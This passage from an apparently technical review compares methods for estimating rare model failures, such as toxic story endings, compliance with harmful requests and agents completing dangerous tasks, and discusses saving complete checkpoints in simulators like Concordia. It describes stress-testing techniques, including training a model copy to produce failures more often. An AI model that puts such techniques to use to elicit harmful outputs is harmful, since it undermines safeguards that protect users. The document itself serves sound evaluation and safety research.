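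The donkey example also shows how much the estimate depends on the definition of failure. In one of the two endings that passed the threshold, the donkey wants to put its head out of a hole and kick it. In the other, it wants to put its head out of a hole in the wall. Few readers would call either ending toxic. The experiment estimated how often a classifier gives a high score, which may differ greatly from how often the model writes something harmful.

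### How much the results vary

A gain of 2.16 is small. The standard deviation of one estimate is still 161% of the true probability, compared with 237% for direct sampling. Splitting with this many texts would have had a relative error of about 5% if the texts had approached the failure in five equally likely steps and all texts at the same step had been equally likely to go on to fail.

The number of failures makes the estimate look more precise than it is. With the best grouping, 77% of the final texts were failures, and Liu and colleagues calculate an effective sample size of 752. That many independent failures would give a relative error of about 4%. The observed spread is about 40 times as large, presumably because most of the failures in a run descend from a few early texts.

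Liu and colleagues use the term "relative error" differently, for the gap between the mean of all the runs and the reference. By this measure, one grouping had an error of 1.0%. But the reference rests on about 13 failures, so its standard error is 28%, and the mean of the runs has a standard error of more than 25%. The agreement to within 1% was therefore largely luck, and differences of this size are no basis for ranking the methods. The reported shares of runs with a zero estimate are all multiples of 1/34, which suggests that the weighted-ensemble results for this opening come from 34 runs instead of 40.

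With the opening "Once upon a time, there was a", grouping by event score alone gave a mean estimate of 0.27 in 100,000, about one eighth of the reference value of 2.19 from a million direct samples. The method is unbiased, so the most likely explanation is apparent bias, meaning that the 40 runs missed the rare, very large estimates that would have raised the mean. Missing them also made the standard deviation too small and the gain, measured at 23.6, too large. Without the direct samples, a researcher would have seen an estimate that looked precise and had no reference to show that it was too low.

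For the cabinet story, Liu and colleagues tried 32 groupings based on internal representations. Most of the groupings switched between the same kinds of signal at slightly different points. Liu and colleagues used all 32 to estimate the same probability, but the mean estimates ranged from 0.36 to 7.0 in 100,000, and 21 of the means were below the reference. Using the second layer instead of the fourth raised the standard deviation from 2.0 to 37 in 100,000.

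Tests on the "Once upon a time" opening gave similarly erratic results. Increasing the number of groups from 12 to 16 changed the gap between the mean and the reference from 10% to 91%. Reducing the number of texts from 14,336 to 12,048 changed it to 96%. Neither change can bias the estimate, so these jumps also suggest that some sets of runs contained rare, large estimates that others missed. Liu and colleagues chose their default grouping because its mean was closest to the reference, which a researcher could not do when the probability is unknown.

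### Larger models and a changed definition of failure

Liu and colleagues also tested two open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They gave each model one harmful request from each of six categories and used an automated judge to decide whether the response complied. Responses had up to 256 tokens. The program regrouped the texts every 16 tokens, using internal representations through token 96 and the judge's score after that. They ran each estimate five times, with 1,024 responses per run, and compared the results with reference values from 10,000 direct samples.

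In all 12 cases, the mean from the combined grouping was within 35% of the reference and closer to it than the mean from the judge's score alone. However, these failures were not very rare. Their probabilities ranged from 0.17% to 3.8%, so direct sampling with 1,024 responses would usually have found some. If the reported plus-or-minus figures are standard deviations between runs, as in the story experiment, the combined grouping was more precise than direct sampling in seven cases and less precise in five. This count is uncertain because five repetitions give only a rough standard deviation. The experiment shows that the method can run on larger models and longer texts, but it is weak evidence that the method is more efficient than direct sampling.

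Weighted ensemble sampling has a clearer advantage when the definition of failure changes after sampling. For a story about a rhinoceros, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold from 5 to 3, which made failure 6.6 times as likely, and rescored the finished texts without generating more. When weighted ensemble sampling used internal representations from the last layer, its mean estimate stayed within 4% of the reference at every threshold. Two rival methods were within 8% at the original threshold but about 60% too low at the lowest. They had learned to generate texts that met the original definition, so their samples contained too few of the texts that counted as failures only under the new one.

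The same reuse should work for fixed effort in a game-master simulation, provided the program keeps every finished story and its weight. In the water company example, 897 of the first 1,000 runs ended without reaching level one, and each has weight 1/1,000. A run that started from level one and ended before level two has weight $0.103/1{,}000$, and so on. If the researcher later decides to count misleading reports as well as false ones, a judge can reread the stored stories and add up the weights of those that meet the new definition. The new estimate would be unbiased, but it could be noisy if misleading reports usually come about in ways the levels did not account for.

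### Importance sampling

The two rivals in that comparison use *importance sampling*. They generate texts from a modified distribution $q$, called the *proposal*, in which failures are more common than under the original distribution $p$. Each failure then counts in proportion to how much less likely it was under the original model:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,\mathbf{1}[x_i \text{ is a failure}].$$

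A failing text that is 1,000 times as likely under the proposal as under the original model is counted with a weight of 1/1,000. The ideal proposal generates only failures, in the same proportions as the original model would, so a single sample would give the exact failure probability. If a proposal makes one kind of failure common but almost never produces another, most estimates are too low, and occasionally an enormous weight makes one far too high.

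One of the two rivals, *twisted sequential Monte Carlo*, comes from *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024). The method learns *twist functions*, which estimate from a partial text how well the finished text will match the target. It uses them to adjust next-token probabilities and to choose which partial texts to copy. When the target is a rare failure, the ideal twist function is proportional to the committor.

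Such functions are hardest to learn when the failure is rare. In *Improving Constrained Language Generation via Self-Distilled Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, Kim, Nam and colleagues (2025) note that the training signal becomes sparse and uninformative when the original model seldom produces the target. They repeatedly retrain the model on its own guided output so that it produces the target more often.

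Adaptive multilevel twisted sequential Monte Carlo (2026), by four of the five weighted-ensemble researchers, uses levels, as splitting does. According to *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026), it trains the twist functions on texts with progressively higher classifier scores. This can provide a training signal before any text has reached the failure. The method needs a continuous score, so it wouldn't work with a judge that only answers yes or no.

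The other rival, by Angell and colleagues (2026), steers the model by changing its internal representations. Yang and colleagues report that this method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling for harmful outputs with probabilities near one in 10,000.

Neither rival did as well on the cabinet story, where each used 10,240 of its 14,336 texts for training. Calculated from the reported standard deviations, their gains were about 0.5 for twisted sequential Monte Carlo and 0.6 for steering, so direct sampling would have been more precise. If we don't count the training texts, the gains rise to about 1.6 and 2.2. Training may therefore be worthwhile if a researcher needs many estimates of the same failure, but not for a single estimate with this many texts.

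### Changing the model's weights

The largest gains come from *iterative unalignment*, Yang and colleagues' method. It trains a copy of the original model to produce the failure more often, then uses the copy as the proposal. The training doesn't need examples of the failure, but it needs a substitute signal that is differentiable, meaning the program can calculate how a small change in the weights would affect the signal.

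If the copy were trained only to fail more often, it might learn one easy way to fail and miss the others. The method therefore penalises the copy for departing from the original model's token probabilities. It adjusts this penalty during training according to the effective sample size, which falls when a few texts have most of the weight.

Yang and colleagues tested more than 300 events on GPT-2 Small, with about 120 million parameters, and a Gemma-2 model with about 2.6 billion. The events had probabilities as low as one in a billion, and each had an independently estimated reference probability. For events defined by the presence of particular tokens, with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling. This figure includes the computation used for training.

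The estimates were still rough. For GPT-2 and events rarer than one in ten million, 128 samples per estimate gave an average 95th-percentile error of 1.2 orders of magnitude, so for a typical event, about 95% of estimates were within a factor of 16 of the true probability. That can be enough to tell a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-a-billion risk, but it is much less precise than a 10% relative error.

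The gain of 800 and the weighted ensemble's gain of 2 are not directly comparable. The events behind the gain of 800 were hundreds or thousands of times rarer, which leaves more room for improvement over direct sampling, and code could easily check whether they had happened. Iterative unalignment requires the model's weights and enough computing power to train them, so researchers who can reach the model only through a company's interface can't use it.

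### Sampling whole texts

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) adapts methods from statistical physics to study unusual values of two measures of TinyStories output. One is the automated readability index, a standard measure of text complexity.

The method defines a series of distributions that increasingly favour extreme values. It samples each one with a Markov chain that repeatedly proposes a change to a complete text and accepts or rejects it. A statistical procedure then combines the samples from all the distributions to estimate probabilities under the original model. Dorman and colleagues estimated probabilities several orders of magnitude smaller than direct sampling could reach with a feasible amount of computation.

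Yang and colleagues point out that direct sampling can't verify the most extreme of these estimates. When they tried the method on events with known probabilities below about one in 100,000, it found no failures. Their explanation is that small changes to a text rarely lead from one isolated kind of failure to another. A similar problem would probably arise in a story. To turn an honest water company into a dishonest one, the chain might have to change many turns at once, because changing only some of them would leave a story that makes little sense.

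### No sampler is both cheap and faithful

Xun and colleagues built a benchmark for a more careful comparison. They used Qwen3.5-0.8B to generate 50 million short responses to each of 20 prompts, one billion in total, and labelled seven behaviours, such as the use of a profane word, by matching text patterns. From these they chose 21 tasks with probabilities between about one in 100,000 and one in ten. Each sampling method had to produce the behaviour in at least 10% of its responses, with a mix of responses as close as possible to the original model's.

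No method was both efficient and accurate. Writing a system prompt or steering the model took little compute, but the results stopped improving after about 100,000 model calls. Fine-tuning the model on real examples of the behaviour caught up after about a million calls and then kept improving. None of the earlier training methods was more efficient than this simple approach, which first has to find the rare examples by direct sampling. *PosteriorBench* measures sample quality rather than the error of probability estimates. The two are related, because importance sampling is unreliable when its proposal misses some kinds of failure.

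The benchmark did not include splitting or weighted ensemble sampling, but its data would test them much better than the toxic stories do. An event with a probability of one in 100,000 occurs about 500 times in 50 million responses, so its reference probability has a standard error below 5%, compared with 28% for the cabinet story. Since the behaviours are yes-or-no, the test would also show how well splitting works when the event itself provides no intermediate score.

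### Splitting over prompts instead of continuations

Two other 2026 methods use splitting to study a different source of rare failures, variation in the prompt. They make the model's response to each prompt deterministic by always taking the most probable next token. Continuations started from the same partial text would therefore all be identical, so the program must instead make small random changes to the prompt, or to an internal representation of it, and reject any that take the score below the current level.

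*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applies adaptive splitting to the internal representations of transformers with one, two and four layers. The rare event is that the model ranks a particular token as the most likely to come next, which has a probability between one in a billion and one in 100,000. When overestimates and underestimates mattered about equally, adaptive splitting outperformed the strongest rival on the one- and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates mattered much more, the rival could do better because it tended to overestimate.

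Parulekar and Liu's method has a bias closely related to that of an incomplete checkpoint. The program draws internal representations from a distribution fitted to a sample of real ones, so even perfect splitting would give the probability under the fitted distribution rather than the real one. They also propose a measure of error that stays finite when an estimate is zero and lets the user set how much more to penalize an underestimate than an overestimate. It would suit comparisons of splitting methods, which can legitimately return zero.

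*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) introduces RARETRAP, a method that requires only sending prompts to a model and reading its responses. RARETRAP draws a short list of random numbers and converts it into a prompt using the vocabulary of a second, openly available model. It then uses splitting to move towards prompts with increasingly extreme responses. The paper studies two behaviours, very long responses and endless repetition, which both have natural numerical scores.

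Eshra and colleagues tested ten open-weight models and two commercial ones, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and obtained estimates with as few as 200 model evaluations. The estimated probabilities apply only to prompts generated in this artificial way, and they depend on the choice of second model. Eshra and colleagues therefore present them as a way to compare models, not to predict how often the behaviour will occur in use.

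For a game-master simulation, methods of this kind would estimate what fraction of many possible openings lead to disaster. The water company simulation has one fixed opening, and its chance of failure comes from the random draws made during the story, so splitting over continuations fits it directly.

### From short texts to a game master

Weighted ensemble sampling and multilevel splitting don't require token probabilities or changes to the language models' weights. A researcher could therefore use them with commercial models, as long as the simulation software can save the full state of a run, restore it and continue from there.

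Importance sampling is harder to apply to a long story because the weight of a run is the product of the ratios for every token generated under changed probabilities. Suppose the logarithm of each ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1. After 20 tokens, the length of the toxic stories, the logarithm of the weight has a standard deviation of about 0.45, which is manageable. After 10,000 tokens, the standard deviation is 10, so weights would routinely differ by a factor of more than 20,000, and a handful of runs would determine the estimate.

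A program could avoid most of this by changing only a few important decisions. For example, the game master could answer yes or no to whether the inspector agrees to look away, with the probability of "yes" raised from 0.2 to 0.5. Runs in which the inspector agrees would then get a weight of $0.2/0.5 = 0.4$, and the other runs $0.8/0.5 = 1.6$. Everything else in the story would keep its original probabilities, and the program could use splitting as well. The program would need the original probability of "yes" in each run, which not every commercial interface provides, and the designer would have to know in advance which decision matters.

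In the toxic-story experiments, the toxicity score was of little use early on. A level function based on a judge's rating of how close the water company is to a false report may have the same problem in the opening scenes. The program could group runs in those scenes by the internal representations of the game master's model and use the judge only later. Where the model's internals are inaccessible, Liu and colleagues suggest text embeddings from a separate model, although they did not test them. It is unclear which representations to use in a game-master simulation, where a single turn involves many model calls with different prompts.

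The saving could be much smaller than in the ideal case, where splitting reduced the water company's million runs to 14,400 partial ones, a factor of about 70. With a gain of 2.16, splitting would take the equivalent of about 460,000 full runs, costing roughly 4.5 million dollars in Concordia. A story with recognisable stages may suit splitting better than 20 tokens from a very small model, but no experiment has yet measured the gain for such a story. A researcher could first check on a small scale by estimating the probability of a milder failure, around one in a hundred, with and without splitting, and comparing the spread of the results.

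## Restarted runs in rule-based simulators and in tests of AI agents

Conventional simulators also allow complete checkpoints, because their programmers defined every variable that affects what happens next. Studies of communication networks and epidemics have used splitting in such simulators. Tests of AI agents are closer to a game-master simulation, but some start from hand-prepared states, which introduces a different error.

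### A network that fails to recover

López modelled a wireless network as a queue of unfinished work. Work arrives at a constant rate, while the network's capacity to handle it falls under random stress and then recovers. The delay is the unfinished work divided by the capacity. The network fails if the delay stays at 100 milliseconds or more for five consecutive seconds. Each run covers 60 simulated seconds in 1,200 steps of 50 milliseconds.

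The state has four variables, namely the backlog, the capacity, the current stress and a counter of how many steps in a row the delay has been too high. The checkpoint stores these and the time. The level function is

$$g = \min\left(\frac{D}{100\text{ ms}},\,1\right) + \frac{c}{100},$$

where $D$ is the delay and $c$ is the counter. It rises from 0 to 1 as the delay approaches the limit, and from 1 to 2 as the delay persists. López placed levels at 0.1, 1, 1.5 and 2, the last of which is the failure.

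Direct sampling and splitting each had a budget of five million steps, enough for about 4,167 complete runs. The smallest nonzero estimate that direct sampling can give is therefore 0.00024. A longer follow-up by López and Azarbahram (2026), *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks*, puts the limit for splitting at about one in 100 million. Splitting could register a probability that small but not estimate it precisely. Both papers plot splitting estimates well below the limit of direct sampling, but neither reports the factor by which splitting reduces computation.

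Their program continues at each level until it has at least 20 successes and 100 attempts. This introduces a small bias, because a program that stops when it reaches its target always stops just after a success. López and Azarbahram show that with a target of $S$ successes, the estimate for a step with probability $p_i$ is too high by a fraction of about $(1-p_i)/S$. At the water company, a target of 20 would make each factor about 4.5% too high and the final estimate about 19% too high. Fixing the number of runs per level in advance avoids this bias.

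The checkpoints can also be used to compare interventions. When the delay first reaches 100 milliseconds, the program can run 25 short simulations from that state for each of several recovery settings, then choose the setting with the best compromise between risk and cost. Similarly, a researcher could restart the water company simulation from its level-two entry states with and without an anonymous hotline for staff. The fractions for the first two levels would still apply, because the hotline would open only after those levels.

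López and Azarbahram also replaced the network's equations with a diffusion model, which produces data by gradually removing noise. They trained it on 20,000 simulated runs to generate the next 16 delays from the last 64 delays and the progress score. Its estimated failure probabilities closely followed those from the equations over a range of traffic levels.

The learned simulator's only inputs are the 64 delays and the score, so its checkpoint is complete without the capacity or the stress. Splitting is therefore unbiased for the learned simulator, and any systematic difference from the equations is an error in the learned model. The 64 delays cover only 3.2 seconds, less than the five-second limit, so the program has to keep the counter separately.

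### Epidemics

*On Computer-Intensive Simulation and Estimation Methods for Rare Event Analysis* (Clémençon, Cousien and colleagues, 2013) applied splitting to epidemic models, with less favourable results. The largest model was of HIV in Cuba. Its state consists of the numbers of susceptible and infected people and the time since each diagnosis, which matters because recently diagnosed people help health workers trace other cases. The rare event was an unusually large epidemic.

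The baseline was a million direct runs, divided into batches of 1,000. Splitting also used 1,000 runs at a time. The table gives mean estimates, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Size of epidemic | Direct sampling | Splitting | Direct batches with no event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,500 | 0.0034 (0.0018) | 0.0035 (0.0017) | 2.4% |
| 8,800 | 0.00017 (0.00040) | 0.00015 (0.00030) | 84.4% |
| 9,000 | 0.000014 (0.00012) | 0.0000043 (0.000044) | 98.6% |

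Clémençon and colleagues argue that the empty batches show the need for splitting. But at the two smaller sizes, splitting was only slightly more precise than direct sampling, and it also had to simulate the replacement runs. At the largest size, its mean was less than a third of the direct estimate, which rests on about 14 events. Estimates from a second version of splitting varied more than those from direct sampling at all three sizes. One likely reason is that the program kept only the best 1% of runs in each round, which left about ten states from which to restart the rest.

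The error was clearer in a simpler model, in which infection spreads in generations. Direct sampling put the probability of a large outbreak at 0.0144, and the versions of splitting that kept 95% of the runs in each round gave about 0.014. All four versions that kept the best half gave about 0.001. These four used a fixed ten rounds, and $0.5^{10}$ is 0.00098, so they apparently kept halving the estimate after every run had reached the required size. Saving complete checkpoints does not prevent this kind of error, which comes from the stopping rule.

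Clémençon and colleagues could find these discrepancies because direct runs took so little compute that they could repeat them a million times. They also had a natural level function, the number of people infected so far, and code could check without error whether the event had occurred. The water company simulation has none of these advantages. Its designer also can't list in advance every fact that matters, because the game master can invent new ones.

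### The milestone method

An AI agent carries out a task over many steps, for example by running commands and reading the results. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues estimated how likely agents were to complete dangerous tasks that they almost never completed, so the rare event was the agent's success. They divided each task into ordered milestones and started the agent at each one as if it had completed the earlier ones, using work from a human-written solution. They then combined the success rates into an estimate for the whole task.

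Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, tested the method on ten tasks with GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo. They made 100 complete runs of each task and 100 attempts at each milestone. They restarted the agent from randomly chosen runs that had passed the previous milestone, instead of using human-written solutions, and kept the text of each run and the number of messages it had left. This procedure is essentially fixed-effort splitting, although they did not call it that.

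With $N$ attempts at each milestone, compared with $N$ complete runs, the variance is never larger, because

$$\sum_i\left(\frac{1}{p_i}-1\right) \le \frac{1}{p}-1.$$

The compute required is roughly comparable, since each attempt covers only part of the task. The proof assumes the milestone estimates are independent, so it omits the extra variance from mixed entry states.

The estimates were good when Højmark and colleagues counted a complete run as successful only if the agent gave the right answer at every milestone, in order. Under that rule, the true success rate fell outside the 97.5% confidence interval for one task out of ten. When only the final answer counted, it fell outside the interval for seven tasks, and all seven estimates were too low. In a scavenger hunt through a series of folders, the method estimated a success rate of 39%, but agents gave the correct final answer in 79%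 of complete runs.

Agents could evidently reach the right answer after missing a milestone, and the method counted such runs as failures. This caused the error, because every run in which the event occurs must count as having passed each level. The checkpoints did not cause it, since the same restarts gave good estimates under the stricter definition. A program could follow the rule by letting a run continue after a wrong intermediate answer and counting a correct final answer as passing all the remaining milestones. These tasks had success rates between 3% and 96%, so the experiment tests the method's bias but not its value for very rare events.

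Højmark and colleagues also examined a method in which an expert picks the most promising of several continuations at each step. This resembles importance sampling but uses the wrong weights. Each step multiplies the estimate by at most one half, even if every continuation would have worked. For one task, the method's estimate was 0.2% when the true rate was 91%.

### What a clean sheet can certify

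Sometimes the agent fails every attempt at every milestone. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) call this record a clean sheet and ask what it implies about an agent that can try many times after release. They reanalysed one of the 2024 tests, in which two Gemini models each failed ten times at each of four milestones.

If the agent has the same probability $p$ of passing each milestone, forty failures in a row have a probability of 2.5% when $p$ is 0.088, so they rule out a higher $p$ at 97.5% confidence. The remaining risk depends on what the agent loses when it fails.

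If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, it needs four successes in a row. With a success probability of $p = 0.088$ per attempt, the probability of this is $p^4$, or about one in 16,600, and the chance of completing the task within $B$ attempts is roughly $Bp^4$. If the agent keeps the milestones it has passed, any four successes are enough, and for small $Bp$ the chance is roughly $(Bp)^4/24$.

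Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculated how many attempts an agent could make before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%. If failures erase all progress, the test record of no successes supports a limit of 169 attempts by a simple bound and 185 by a computer-assisted proof. If the agent keeps its progress, the limit is only 10. At $p = 0.088$, ten attempts give a 0.8% chance of completion, and an eleventh raises it to 1.2%.

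The difference grows with the number of attempts. Certifying a risk of at most one in 10,000 over a million attempts would take about 1,200 failed tests if failures erase all progress, and about 16 million if they erase none.

The water company might also stay close to failure after its managers vote against hiding the fault, because someone who still knows about it can propose hiding it again at the next meeting. Splitting would count the later votes, but a test that allowed only one vote from a prepared scene would miss them.

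### One hidden cause

The certificate depends on what Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call the *transport assumption*. When an agent arrives at a milestone, its chance of passing must be no higher than the rate measured from the prepared state. This has to hold whatever happened to the agent beforehand, not just on average, and the test can't check it.

The average success rate at each milestone isn't enough to calculate the probability of passing them all. For example, a task might have two milestones and one hidden cause that decides every attempt. The agent always succeeds if the cause is present, which happens with probability $r$, and always fails otherwise. A fresh test at either milestone therefore succeeds with probability $r$, and multiplying the two rates gives $r^2$. But if an agent passes the first milestone, the cause must be present, so it also passes the second, and the true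 probability of passing both is $r$. If $r$ is 0.01, the product is one in 10,000, while the true probability is one in 100.

Splitting with complete checkpoints gives the right answer, $r$, because about a fraction $r$ of the first runs reach level one, every saved state contains the cause, and all the restored runs succeed. If the checkpoint omits the cause and the program draws it again when restoring a run, the average estimate is $r^2$, which is an extreme case of the bias from missing memory.

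### Prepared states and reached states

A run reaches an entry state by itself, whereas a person writes a prepared state. Suppose a researcher writes a level-three scene for the water company. Runs restarted from it produce a false report with probability 0.46 if the scene includes the inspector's promise and 0.01 if it doesn't. Neither figure equals 0.1, the average over the entry states that runs reach.

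Even if the program saves and restores a prepared scene perfectly, it can still give the wrong answer, because the test measures $g(s^*)$ for one chosen state $s^*$, while splitting needs the average of $g(s)$ over the entry states.

Prepared states can also differ from reached ones in less obvious ways. An agent that starts from an expert's solution has tidy files and no record of its own mistakes, which may help it, but it has also missed what it would have learned by doing the work. A handwritten scene at the water company might leave 30 turns for the false report when most runs reach that point with 12 turns left. The direction of the resulting error is hard to predict, and the experiments by Højmark and colleagues don't measure the error because their restarts used reached states.

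Prepared states are still useful when no run gets past an early level, because there are then no entry states for testing later levels. A researcher can use prepared states to show that a later step is possible or to develop a level function. When some runs do reach a level, the researcher can compare restarts from the reached states with restarts from the prepared scene. If 100 restarts from reached states gave ten false reports and 100 from the prepared scene gave one, the scene would be a poor substitute for the reached states.

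### Restarting agents from their own runs

Several 2026 projects restart agents from states in their own runs. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) does this for coding agents that had failed to fix software problems. For each step of 107 failed runs, it estimates the probability that an agent restarted from there would succeed. This probability is a committor, with success as the event.

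They then compared these probabilities with the judgements of four language models, each asked to find the first mistake in a run. At 66% of the steps that the judges marked, the chance of success did not drop. Only 7 of 188 answers identified the decisive step. A language-model judge may therefore be unreliable as a level function, though finding a mistake in a coding run differs from rating how close a story is to disaster.

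These projects save different amounts of the state. *SPROUT* (2026), a system for training coding agents, runs each attempt in its own virtual machine and saves the file system and the agent's conversation so far after every turn. It forbids background processes, so everything else that lasts from one turn to the next is on disk. *RippleCP* (2026) saves the working files and the transcript but not running processes or tool sessions. If an agent started a server before the checkpoint, the restored transcript might refer to a server that is no longer running. A game-master simulation could adopt SPROUT's approach by requiring every component to keep its lasting information in the memory bank or in grounded variables.

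*SecondChance* (2026) tests whether agents recover from errors, and it includes a simulated user. It restores the environment and the history the agent saw, then checks the result against recorded tool outputs, database values and fingerprints of the state before the agent acts. The simulated user then replies to the new continuation instead of repeating the replies from the original run. If that user had private memories, the checkpoint would need to save them too, as it would a game master's memories.

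### Simulations with several characters

No published study appears to have used splitting to estimate a failure probability in a language-model simulation with several characters. The closest work found is *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity Guided User Simulation*, which introduces DIVERT, a method for testing customer-service agents in conversation with a simulated user. DIVERT saves the full state of the agent and its environment at points in the conversation and starts new branches from those points. This avoids regenerating the same opening and helps find failures that only unusual user behaviour would trigger.

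DIVERT is designed to find varied failures, not to measure how often they occur. If it favours unusual user replies, the share of branches that fail will not equal the probability of failure in ordinary conversations. *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) traces extreme events in simulations with many language-model agents back to the agents and actions that contributed to them. These contributing actions could suggest which early events to use as levels.

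To estimate how often failures occur, DIVERT would have to weight its branches as splitting does. It would also have to draw the user's replies from the same distribution as in an ordinary conversation, or correct for the difference.

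## What simulation software saves, what it has left out, and how to test a checkpoint

Correct weights don't help if the restored runs lack part of the state. A researcher trying splitting with a game master could start with Concordia, which can already save a run partway through and restore it, but its developers have several times had to correct what it saves.

### Concordia's checkpoints

At first Concordia could save only parts of a simulation. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of gdm-concordia* (2025), a copy of the project's release notes, records that version 1.8.6 (October 2024) could save two kinds of agent to a file. A month later, version 1.8.9 corrected how the memory bank saved times. Version 1.7.0 (September 2024) had already fixed a more serious fault, in which the function that built a game master made a new memory on every call and ignored any memory the user supplied. A user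 who passed in a saved memory would have got a game master without it.

Version 2.0.0, released on 4 July 2025, introduced checkpoints of whole simulations. The program can write one at the end of each turn and load it later. Every component must provide a function that returns its variables (*get_state*) and one that restores them (*set_state*), but nothing checks that *get_state* returns every variable that matters. Version 2.0.1, released three days later, added both functions to the component that holds an entity's most recent observations.

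In August 2025, version 2.1.0 fixed the saving of action specifications, which tell an entity what kind of action to return. It also let a researcher's code receive the simulation's state after every step. This suits splitting better than saving files periodically, because the code can compute the level function at each step and save a run as soon as it reaches a level.

Version 2.3.0 (February 2026) fixed a memory bank that dropped repeated identical actions. Google DeepMind's *Releases* (2026), the project's GitHub page, lists "Add missing variables in get_state/set_state methods for all components" under version 2.4.0 (March 2026). So for eight months after checkpoints were introduced, some components had been saving less than their full state.

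The release notes show that Concordia checkpoints omitted some variables, but the entry for version 2.4.0 doesn't list them. They could have included a label used only in the log, which wouldn't affect the simulation, or a component's record of who knows about the fault, which could. The notes don't give the size of any resulting bias, and nobody seems to have measured how much an incomplete checkpoint changed the probability of any outcome.

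A memory bank that drops repeated actions biases splitting if it drops them only on saving or loading, but not if it drops them in every run, including uninterrupted ones. Researchers should still use version 2.4.0 or later and check any components they wrote themselves, because the library's developers can't have fixed those.

### What a complete checkpoint holds

The list is fairly long for a game-master simulation. For each item, the right-hand column gives an example of what could happen at the water company if the checkpoint left it out.

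| Part of the state | Possible effect of losing it |
|---|---|
| Every entity's memories, in order and with duplicates | The inspector's promise disappears, or three refusals become one |
| Observations written but not yet delivered | A manager never hears that the inspection has moved |
| Scene and turn counters, and who acts next | The run gets extra turns in which to fail |
| Actions attempted but not yet resolved | A manager opens the report file and nothing comes of it |
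| Each component's variables, such as plans, summaries and grounded variables | The count of managers who agree returns to zero |
| Prompts and settings | The game master narrates at a different temperature (the setting for how random its replies are) |
| Versions of the models and the code | The same situation leads to different probabilities |
| State held by outside services | A database still contains a report that another branch issued |

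A checkpoint may need to include values that a component has worked out from other values, even if it seems possible to compute them again after a restore. ClimaCoupler, a program that joins separate models of parts of the climate into one simulation, is an example. CliMA's *Checkpointer*, a page of its documentation, explains that the states of the component models should in theory determine everything that follows, but describes restarting from those states alone as "currently impossible".

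ClimaCoupler saves its component models' caches of intermediate values along with their states, partly because two components can set the same quantity. The surface models should determine how much sunlight the ground reflects, and the atmosphere model should only use the result. But the atmosphere model can also run by itself, so it can set this value too. Its cache is also large, and changing one value may require changing another elsewhere. ClimaCoupler leaves out items such as pointers, which are memory addresses that are no longer valid after a restart.

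A game master could have the same problem. Suppose one component writes a summary of the situation every five turns, and the program restores a run three turns after the last summary. An unbroken run would still be using that summary, so the checkpoint has to include its text. If the program recomputed the summary instead, it would write a new one from a later memory bank and with new random draws.

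Prompts, settings and code are easy to overlook because they don't change during a run, but they can change between runs, and a splitting study may take weeks. Version 1.8.3 of Concordia altered a widely used memory component so that it no longer favoured recent or important memories, and the developers warned that many agents might behave differently. Version 2.1.0 fixed the temperature at 1.0 for all OpenAI models because GPT-5 crashed at any other value. If the researcher upgraded between level one and level two, the two fractions would come from different simulations, and their product would not be the failure probability of either one.

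### State outside the program

Software can save only the state it can access. The R package *individual* simulates epidemics person by person, and its developers at MRC-IDE warn that it does not save or restore state kept outside its own objects. *AgentRewind* (2026), which returns AI agents to earlier points in their work, restores only the files in the folders it tracks.

The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) gives one of the fuller lists of what to save. It describes checkpoints that record the progress on hard tasks of agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. Each checkpoint links a snapshot of the machine to the actions that led there, the history visible to the model, its summary and notes, any guidance it had received, the model and tool configuration, and the remaining budget. The report adds that external services need their own way to isolate and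 restore state. For example, if the water company's characters could send messages through a real mail server, ten branches from one entry state would all write to the same inbox unless each had its own copy.

The server that runs the language model can also hold state. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test in which cached computations from an abandoned branch changed a decision in 25 of 63 cases, even though the request no longer contained the abandoned text.

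### One moment for everything

The saved parts must also come from the same moment. *SPROUT* allows a branch only where the coding agent's saved files and conversation describe the same point in the run. It doesn't branch in the middle of a turn, because the agent has already committed to all of that turn's commands. After the first command, the files have changed, but there is no matching conversation for the model to continue from.

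If the water company's checkpoint held the game master's memory from turn 25 and the characters' memories from turn 24, the restored manager might repeat a phone call that had already happened. Concordia's end-of-turn checkpoints avoid this when characters take turns. With its asynchronous engine, the characters may never all be between actions at the same time, so the program would have to pause them before saving.

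A run can still be split between a character's attempt and its outcome if the checkpoint includes the unresolved action, but not all software would allow this. *Agent libOS* (2026), an operating layer for AI agents, records the model's pending actions in its checkpoints but deliberately discards them when it forks a new copy. That may be a sensible precaution for agents that act on the real world, but in splitting, the copies would lose the pending action that made the run worth copying.

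*Business Arena* (2026), which tests agents that run businesses in a simulated marketplace, gives a reason to save this material directly. Its marketplace is stored in a database, which is easy to copy. The state of the program around the model is harder to copy, and the developers couldn't recover it exactly from the run's logs and the agent's files. Before the first model call in a new branch, Business Arena checks digital fingerprints of the saved data and makes sure that the system message, which contains the model's standing instructions, appears exactly once.

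### Fresh random numbers for estimates, saved ones for tests

A checkpoint should restore everything except the state of the random-number generator, because splitting needs fresh draws in every branch. The package *individual* provides fresh draws by default, so runs resumed from the same saved state diverge.

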